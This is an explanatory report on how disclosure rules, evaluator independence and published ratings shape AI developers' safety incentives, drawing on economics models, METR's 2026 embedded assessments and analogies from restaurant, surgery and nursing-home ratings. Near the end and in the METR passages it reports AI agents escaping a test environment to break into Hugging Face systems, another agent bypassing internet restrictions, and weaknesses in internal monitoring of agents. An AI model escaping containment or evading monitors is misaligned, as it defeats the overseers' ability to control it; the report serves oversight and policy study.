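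A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell similarly conclude in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that firms learn more about the risks of their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about unfavourable findings. Mandatory disclosure tells the public more of what firms already know. Either rule can leave the public better informed, depending on which effect is larger.

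Dye's example shows how large the first effect can be. When 30% of developers are untested, a developer that does not know its score has a reputation of 35.4 if it does not test. If it tests, it can publish a score above 35.4 and hide a lower one, which gives it an average reputation of 56.3. Testing is therefore worth 20.9 points. If it must instead publish any result, and readers regard untested developers as average, it can expect a reputation of 50 whether or not it tests, so even a small testing cost is enough to deter it.

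Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, raise a problem for the milder remedy too, which is to state only whether a test took place. In their model, a firm chooses what evidence to gather, with finer evidence costing more, and then decides whether to pay a third party to certify it. If the audience can watch the firm gather evidence, the firm gathers nothing useful, because it would rather not look and being watched lets it commit to that. If the audience cannot watch, and both gathering and certifying are cheap enough, the firm gives in to the temptation to check, and the audience sometimes learns something. The audience is never worse off when the firm gathers evidence in secret, and is often better off. Even in secret, the firm gathers only very coarse evidence, which is either good enough to certify or bad enough to hide.

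In these models, a firm runs tests only to impress outsiders. But AI developers need many results themselves, to decide which safeguards an AI model requires and to find faults before customers do, so they would run most of those tests under any disclosure rule. The objection is stronger for expensive tests that a developer could do without, perhaps including large uplift trials. It is weaker if readers suspect that a company declined to test because it feared the result. The company's reputation without a result would then be below 50, and testing would be worthwhile again.

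Requiring developers to test changes the result more reliably. If readers know that every developer must run a particular test, no developer can claim to have no score. The untested share in Dye's formula falls to zero, and readers can take silence as a sign of a bad score even if publishing remains voluntary. Whitmeyer and Zhang's firm gathers nothing because it is allowed to, and a testing requirement would remove that option. China's latest AI safety framework lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators, but The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis reads it as imposing no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do.

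A duty that did not specify the test would achieve much less. A developer could comply by testing an early version of the model with 20 people in each group, then truthfully report that it had detected no meaningful uplift.

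## What outside evaluators publish

An outside evaluator can refuse to run a weak test or sign a vague sentence, but it also chooses how much of its own work to publish, and it may benefit most from publishing very little. Alessandro Lizzeri's classic paper *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a certifier with no competitors and finds that it makes the most money by showing buyers almost nothing. In the model, sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The certifier sets a fee, decides in advance how much of each result buyers will see, and tests the goods of any seller that pays.

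Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that readers assume an uncertified developer scores 0. If the certifier publishes no scores and certifies everyone who pays, readers assume certified developers score 50, the average. The certifier can therefore charge every developer, even the worst, a fee worth nearly 50 points of reputation. If it published exact scores, its most profitable fee would be 50 points. Developers scoring below 50 would gain too little from a certificate to pay that, so the certifier's income would average 25 points per developer, about half as much as before.

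The certifier in this example is independent and never lies, yet developers gain nothing by improving their scores. If some goods are worse than useless, Lizzeri's certifier reveals slightly more. It refuses to certify those goods, so a certificate shows that a good meets the lowest acceptable standard.

AI evaluators are in a somewhat different position. Readers rarely assume the worst of a developer that no outsider has reviewed, and some leading evaluators charge no fee. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but in his model certifiers always follow the disclosure rule they announced. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill may be tempted to soften a result after seeing it.

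### Who chooses, pays and admits the evaluator

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, measured this temptation in pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop in false reports was due to the payment alone.

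AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, to be "meaningfully independent", embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee would meet the payment condition, but Accenture's other work for Anthropic would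 break the business condition if that work is significant.

METR avoids the problem of being paid by developers but still depends on them for access. It states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and free tokens (the units used to measure model usage). METR has disclosed that these benefits encourage it to stay on good terms with AI companies, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. An evaluator has much less to report if developers stop inviting it, so the need for access can create pressure much as a fee would.

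Developers also control the timetable. OpenAI agreed to give the biology evaluator SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

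Evaluators' incentives do not always favour leniency. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators attract more attention with alarming findings about what a model can do, and that developers often welcome them because they make the product look powerful. On this view, the pressure to please may distort evaluators' choice of tests more than their conclusions.

Disclosure under AEF-1 doesn't remove any of these conflicts, but it gives readers a better idea of how much bias to allow for.

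### Four amounts of disclosure

An evaluator with more access can find more but may not be free to publish the additional findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines assessments in which outside staff have employee-like access to a developer's systems, people and documents. It describes four options for what the evaluator might publish: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report or a detailed report. The developer receives the full findings privately under all four options.

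If the evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell a developer that had a review from one that didn't, so they think the same of both. Private findings may be enough when a flaw is easy to fix. After METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, Anthropic repaired one of them in less than 24 hours. But a developer could put off a harder repair for a year without customers or regulators knowing.

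A statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates, shows that the developer was willing to be reviewed. That willingness is evidence of care if careless developers would refuse, but it means little if any developer can host a review and keep the results private. In that case, the developer has a reason to host reviews but no additional reason to do well in them, much as in Lizzeri's example. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders may treat participation as proof that a developer's practices are adequate.

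A summary report gives the main findings and recommendations, and describes what access the evaluators had and what they could not establish. Outsiders have to take the reasoning behind the findings on trust. Once the summary is public, a developer can lose customers over a bad finding. If it publishes a response that names the people responsible and sets deadlines, missing a deadline can embarrass it again. These effects depend on what the summary includes, and Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to omit near misses, since a developer can point out that they caused no harm even if they exposed an important weakness.

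A detailed report adds the methods, the specific findings with their evidence, and the unresolved questions. Outsiders can then tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones and judge whether a proposed repair deals with the fault. This puts the most pressure on the developer, because outsiders can more easily recognise a token response. But such reports take longer to prepare and are more likely to expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, so a developer may refuse to take part or redact the passages that readers most need. Charnock and colleagues still recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact only narrowly, and evaluators would say whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

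### The exit clause

Charnock and colleagues also discuss adding an exit clause to either kind of report. The developer could block the findings, but the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade reluctant developers to take part, though it would also let them suppress adverse findings. How much they could suppress depends on what readers infer from a blocked report.

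Suppose that 20 of 100 reviews are adverse, and that developers publish every favourable report and block every adverse one. If somebody announces every review and readers know about the clause, they can work out that all 20 blocked reports are adverse, so blocking a report does not help the developer's reputation. It may even do harm, because readers cannot tell whether the criticism in a blocked report is mild or grave. Developers that received only mild criticism would therefore be under pressure to publish it, an effect called unravelling.

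Developers may block favourable reports too, perhaps because the evidence contains a trade secret or their lawyers object to releasing anything during a lawsuit. The table uses invented rates to show the effect. Readers value a developer at 100 if they know its review was favourable and at 0 if they know it was adverse. The last column compares the reward for earning a favourable review with what it would be if evaluators published everything.

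| Favourable reports blocked for other reasons | Share of blocked reports that are adverse | Reputation after a blocked report | Share of incentive kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | 17 | 79% |
| 10% | 71% | 29 | 64% |
| 25% | 50% | 50 | 38% |
| 50% | 33% | 67 | 17% |

In the 25% row, developers block 20 adverse reports and 20 of the 80 favourable ones, so readers value a developer with a blocked report at 50. A developer that does enough safety work to turn an adverse review into a favourable one has a three-in-four chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-four chance of staying at 50. Its reputation rises by 37.5 points on average, compared with 100 points under full publication. Even a 5% rate of innocent blocking removes about a fifth of the incentive, because favourable reviews are much more common than adverse ones.

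Announcing the review matters just as much. Suppose developers never block a favourable report, but only half of them have a review and nobody announces it. Out of 100 developers, 40 publish a favourable report, 10 hide an adverse one and 50 have nothing to publish, so only one in six silent developers is hiding a report. If the 50 without a review are as safe on average as the others, readers value silent developers at 67, and only a third of the incentive remains. An announcement without a publication date causes a milder version of the same problem, because readers can't tell a review in progress from a blocked one.

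An exit clause could still be worth having if it brought in enough developers. With 25% innocent blocking, it would need to make reviews about 2.7 times as common to keep the total incentive unchanged, assuming that developers without a review feel no pressure. An evaluator could restore most of the lost information by announcing whether its blocked findings were adverse, but a developer that wanted the clause would be very unlikely to agree to that. It might accept a milder rule, under which the evaluator confirms that a trade secret or a legal problem really was the reason for the block.

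### What METR and Redwood published in 2026

In March, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks testing only some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. METR considered some of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that outside testing would have missed them. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators have kept editorial control of the public reports in assessments so far. But METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up, and METR's report described no formal procedure for handling a serious concern that Anthropic declined to address.

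METR included the pilot's findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read those models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR notified them by sending a draft of the public version a week before publication, but did not seek their approval.

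METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It also said that some interesting supporting detail had been removed without any note in the text. It wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the process. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims, and offered companies a "silent exit option". Judging by the name, a company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. If so, readers cannot tell whether all the companies that started the exercise finished it.

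The report's scope also limits how much any one company can gain from it. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to combine assessments of individual developers into public assessments of the whole industry. That suits readers who want to know whether AI development is currently dangerous. But if they see only an average for four developers, a developer that improves by four points raises the average by one, and its three rivals share the credit.

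METR (2026) also criticised a single company in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated AI research and found that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR explained its objections, so readers can decide whether they agree. The review also shows that an evaluator can publish an adverse verdict on a developer it depends on for access.

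In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigated an incident at OpenAI. The company's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluators had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to resolve questions raised by earlier drafts. They could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

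The resulting report describes its methods, evidence and access limitations, and explains the significance of the redactions. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. Most of what the evaluators learned was non-public, so this right was nearly as strong as a right to block the report. OpenAI did not use it that way, but readers depended on OpenAI choosing not to.

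METR's review of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows that outside evaluators may reach only a rough conclusion even with deep access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

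uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces the report in German, sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had taken place, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also supplied a table of important evidence that it could or could not discuss. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

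Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster development is itself the danger, but outsiders cannot judge whether it covers everything Anthropic removed. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, especially regretted the loss of METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR had found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its view several times and was not confident, so readers had good reason to want to check its judgement.

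An independent evaluator still added something Anthropic could not have supplied alone. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Data on newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate of that acceleration, from 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 in METR's figure on the same index.

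### Evidence or verdicts

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove and nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they should not have to rely on evaluators for difficult scientific judgements that they could make themselves if they had the evidence.

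She expects three groups to benefit. Developers would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they rarely can through private channels because sharing with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who bear the risk of a catastrophe and gain less from speed, could help set standards, and readers could judge the evaluators.

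The last benefit concerns reputation. Outsiders can't observe an evaluator's effort any better than a developer's. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a thorough evaluator and an overly friendly one may both write "low risk", and the developer has good reason to hire the friendly one. Publishing methods and evidence helps outsiders tell the two apart, which gives evaluators their own reputational incentive to be thorough and makes it harder for developers to gain credibility by hiring a lenient one. Cotra acknowledges limits in her own organisation's work. The Hugging Face report had an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code.

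The case for simpler verdicts is that many readers cannot assess detailed evidence. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers and investors cannot tell responsible developers from those that merely use the same language, and so discount everyone's claims. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification, based on what systems do in real use, that outsiders could recognise and compare. They also point out that a developer that documents its own weaknesses risks lawsuits and helps competitors that say little about theirs.

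Leicht wants a clear conclusion for a different reason. The same result can alarm a reader who notices that a model did something dangerous and reassure one who notices that the testers prompted it to. Publishing more evidence may not settle that disagreement. He therefore suggests that evaluations end in a recommendation, possibly made by a separate body, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. People could then also judge an evaluator by whether the warnings proved justified.

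Certification is not yet practical. Charnock and colleagues see a use for standard ratings where evaluators' scopes and methods are similar enough to compare, but the reviews of 2026 differed far too much. A three-week test of monitoring, a six-day investigation of an incident and an eleven-week study of research speed cannot sensibly share a scale. A certificate would also make unsettled science look settled. Evaluators can already standardise how they describe their working conditions, as AEF-1 does, so that every report states how long the work took and what conflicts of interest the evaluator had. An evaluator can then give busy readers a verdict as long as it publishes the evidence behind it, because experts who find the verdict unjustified can say so in public.

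### What developers have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposed publication terms, Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish Amodei's promise of an ongoing arrangement from Altman's promise, and record only general support from the heads of xAI and Microsoft.

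Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which is weaker. As NPR describes it, the companies voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could do that and keep every finding private.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, has endorsed embedded assessments provided that evaluators have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and rewards that depend on the findings. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture does not settle all of these conditions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each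 company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic has said it will name other evaluators. Anthropic has also discussed a role for METR, which would use its own funding.

Accenture's team does not appear to have published any findings by the second half of November. METR's November report came from the kind of access an embedded evaluator would have, but McCandlish described it as separate from the commitment and said the work began well before the commitment was made. The report is still a useful test of Amodei's proposed limits on redaction. Under those limits, Anthropic could have removed the same evidence by calling it commercially sensitive, and readers could not have told how much of it really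 was.

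## Whether published ratings change behaviour

Better access and fuller reports motivate developers only if people act on what they read and developers change their behaviour in response. AI evaluations are too new to show whether either happens. Restaurants, hospitals and nursing homes have had public ratings for decades, and researchers have studied the effects.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put inspection results in restaurant windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years. From January 1998 they also issued a card showing an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the numerical score for anything lower.

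*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspections happened at random times, so some restaurants received a hygiene grade card months before others, and those still waiting served as a comparison group for revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once a restaurant had to display its card, revenue rose by 5.7% with an A and 0.7% with a B, and fell by 1% with a C. The average restaurant had about $260,000 a year in food sales, so an A brought in about $13,000 a year more than a B.

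Inspection scores also rose, by 4.4 points or 5.3%, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. The evidence for this is a little weaker than for the revenue finding, because every inspection after January 1998 came with a card, so Jin and Leslie had to rely mainly on comparing scores before and after that date.

In cities that had not yet made display compulsory, scores rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much as where it was compulsory. That looks like the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, but owners may have been preparing for a rule they expected. Later evidence from a voluntary scheme fits the prediction less well. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that the better A restaurants tended not to display their grades, while the weaker As and better Bs displayed theirs to stand out. A developer with a strong reputation might likewise skip a test, so a missing result does not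 always indicate a poor one.

A restaurant's score can rise because its kitchen is cleaner or because the inspector is more lenient. Scores dropped just after the television broadcast, presumably because the publicity made inspectors stricter. To show that the kitchens themselves had improved, Jin and Leslie used hospital records and reported that the cards had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

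In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over new grading schemes and found that officials and commentators had cited that figure in 61% of them. They reproduced the result, then applied the same method to the rest of Southern California as if it had also introduced grades in 1998. The method showed a fall of about 27% in Los Angeles and 24% in the counties that had not introduced grades.

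The drop in illness was likely due to the end of a salmonella outbreak that had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, which investigators traced mainly to one large egg ranch. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California but found it insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. One explanation they offered was that the grades also had effects outside Los Angeles County. That is hard to reconcile with Orange County, where the spillover would have had to be larger than the effect in Los Angeles.

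None of this proves that the cards failed to protect anyone. In a working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader pointed out that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions. They also did not challenge the findings on revenue and scores, so we still have evidence that customers responded, but not that food became safer. Showing that published AI ratings prevent disasters will be harder, because such disasters are much rarer than food poisoning.

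Valuable grades also lead businesses to focus on reaching the cut-offs. Los Angeles inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, so a restaurant on 87 could reach an A just by getting rid of the cockroaches. In New York, a restaurant earns an A with 13 violation points or fewer. Ben Wellington, who analyses city data on his blog I Quant NY, showed in 2014 that restaurants cluster at 12 and 13 points and that few get 14. Owners may be fixing just enough to get an A, or inspectors may be overlooking the last violation. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, which leaves almost no incentive under the formula for grades. An AI developer whose model is close to a danger threshold has a similar reason to look for one more favourable test.

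Presentation affects how strongly customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco. Posting the scores cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get another. This fits Saeedi and Shourideh's case for showing failures in detail and grouping the good results.

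Even before hygiene grade cards, restaurants had some reason to stay clean because customers could learn from their own experience. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, found that this incentive was stronger for chain restaurants, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's name, and stronger where more customers came back. Businesses that pay for an AI model every month are also repeat customers, which should give developers a similar incentive to fix the faults those customers can notice.

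AILuminate's grades are the AI ratings most like the restaurant hygiene card, because an outside body runs a standard test and turns the score into a grade. But diners see the card as they enter and are themselves at risk of getting ill, whereas AI customers have to look for a grade, and a dangerous model may put people at risk who have never used it.

### Surgeons' report cards and nursing homes' stars

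Leslie himself warned against applying the lesson everywhere in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). His example was American health plans, whose customers disagree about how much cost matters. A single grade would not mean the same thing to all of them, and the plans might change their behaviour to fit the criteria even if the criteria were poor.

Publishing ratings can go badly, as it did in heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for coronary bypass operations by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The results looked excellent at first. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years.

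In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues used Medicare records to compare New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country before and after the two states published report cards. They studied elderly heart patients in general as well as those who had surgery. After publication, surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

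Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 2.9%. Adjusting for illness should cancel out this drop, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see things that the state's data do not record.

AI developers cannot choose who uses a public model, but they can decide which requests it will answer. A model that refuses every question about viruses will do well on a misuse test, and its score will not count the vaccine researchers it failed to help. Developers can also choose easier tests, as surgeons chose easier patients. AI differs from surgery in the outcome data available. Surgical deaths are common enough to count, and Dranove and colleagues found the problem because Medicare kept records on patients who never had an operation,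 but nobody keeps such records for AI.

Nursing homes offer a clearer comparison between inspected and self-reported results. Since December 2008, the US government has given each home one to five stars. The overall rating starts from state health inspections and moves up or down with staffing and quality measures. Homes originally reported their own figures for both measures, but the government now uses payroll records for staffing.

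Families use star ratings when choosing a nursing home. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky found in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (2016) that one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. Before the stars, the government had published separate quality measures with no overall grade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Werner and colleagues that found those measures also steered patients to better homes, but with a "minimal" effect. The two periods differ in other ways, but the contrast supports the idea that a coarse rating can make up for lost detail by reaching more people.

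The self-reported part of the rating proved unreliable. Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry (2020) used hospital claims to identify about 150,000 falls that caused major injuries to nursing home residents. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them in the data used for the ratings. In *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (2014), The New York Times examined more than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor quality. Nearly two-thirds had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures, which relied on the homes' own figures.

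A system card mixes sources in much the same way, with a few outside findings among many tests the developer ran itself, and readers can't tell from a verdict based on both which source determined it. Nursing homes face stricter checks, however, because state inspectors arrive unannounced and have legal authority to enter, while AI evaluators need an invitation. Researchers could also check the homes' reports against hospital bills, which the homes did not write. Outsiders have no equivalent record for checking a developer's figure for sandbox escapes.

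### People choosing between AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents in total.

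Erlei and colleagues varied how many of the ten systems were poor: three, six or nine, depending on the group. Participants did not know the number. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others, under partial disclosure, also saw an accuracy score from testing. All good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, which then performed badly in use. Full disclosure added a rating of each system's training data, which revealed exactly which systems were good. Only one group of 30 people had full disclosure, and nine of their ten systems were poor.

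The same high score therefore meant different things in different markets. The table's middle columns follow from the experiment's design, and the last column gives the measured gain from showing accuracy scores, out of a possible 300 coins per set of ten decisions.

| Poor systems | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Expected share of correct answers from it | Coins gained from the scores |
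|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 88% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 of 10 | 67% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 of 10 | 25% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. On that assumption, participants who saw only accuracy scores would have done better never to delegate when there were nine poor systems, but they still delegated about a third of their decisions. The experiment gives a fair picture of what happens when developers train for a well-known test, since a high score is no longer useful once enough weak systems can get one.

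Partial disclosure led people to choose better systems when they delegated, but not to delegate more often. Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per set of ten decisions compared with no disclosure, but participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to systems they could tell were right 90% of the time. On average they gave up 147 coins over the session, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

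This reluctance costs users money, but it matters less for a developer's incentive, which depends on how much more business a good system gets than a poor one. With one good system, nine poor ones and no disclosure, people chose almost at random, so the good system handled about 3% of all decisions. Under full disclosure it handled nearly 58%. Such customers would give a developer a strong reason to build the good system, even though many of them still preferred their own judgement.

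The experiment measured users' choices and held the systems' quality fixed, so it doesn't show whether developers would respond. The fault it studied also cost users their own money and became visible after every decision. A customer comparing two models' biological safeguards gets no such feedback.

### Models of market and press pressure

Economists and computer scientists have modelled developers' incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer whose model is used by several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine. The developer's reputation doesn't suffer directly, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the businesses money and it can charge them more.

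The developer gets only part of that saving. If a flat subscription fee gives it a share φ of the gain, and n units of its safety data are worth n^ρ units of a customer's own, with ρ between 0 and 1, then the developer collects φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times as much data as would be best for the industry as a whole. This holds as long as customers do some safety training themselves. If φ and ρ are both one half, the developer collects a quarter of the best amount. Customers make up the difference with their own training, so the final product is just as safe, but at a higher cost.

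Tsoy's result depends on customers bearing the cost of accidents and knowing how much the developer has invested before they agree a price. A good public summary could tell them some of this. The model covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, where customers could not compensate for safety work the developer had not done. For example, a travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it cannot stop the developer's own agents from breaking out of a test environment.

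The press can also put pressure on developers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI search summaries suggesting adding glue to pizza sauce in 2024. The story spread, and Google changed the feature. In the paper's model, developers choose whether to build a safe product, and users decide whether to adopt it. Users can pay to follow a careful news outlet, which identifies safe and unsafe developers correctly with probability q, or follow a careless one that guesses.

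Their payoffs imply a simple condition. If a share x of users follow the careful outlet, each adoption is worth b to the developer and safety costs c, then safety pays when

x(2q − 1)b > c

With b at 0.4 and c at 0.1, two of the paper's values, an outlet that is right 90% of the time makes safety worthwhile if 31% of users follow it, while one that is right 70% of the time needs 63%. If the outlet is right less than 62.5% of the time, safety is not worthwhile even if everyone follows it. Coarse summaries affect q, the outlet's accuracy, because a journalist who has only the word "low" for two different models cannot tell readers which one is safer.

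Gains in safety can also reverse in this model. When most products are safe, users stop paying for careful news, and unsafe developers return until the news is worth buying again. From about 39% of possible starting points, the market ends up with unsafe products that nobody adopts. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to a product's own users.

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) add regulators and let commentators decide whether to investigate. In their model, a commentator investigates only if doing so costs less than the damage it expects guessing to do to its reputation. That damage depends on how many followers the commentator has and how often a guess would be wrong. If nine in ten developers are careful, a commentator who always says "safe" is usually right and has little reason to check. Balabanova and colleagues conclude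 that good governance depends partly on making high-quality commentary worth its cost.

### After the incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 seem to offer a natural test. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September another agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found faults in it.

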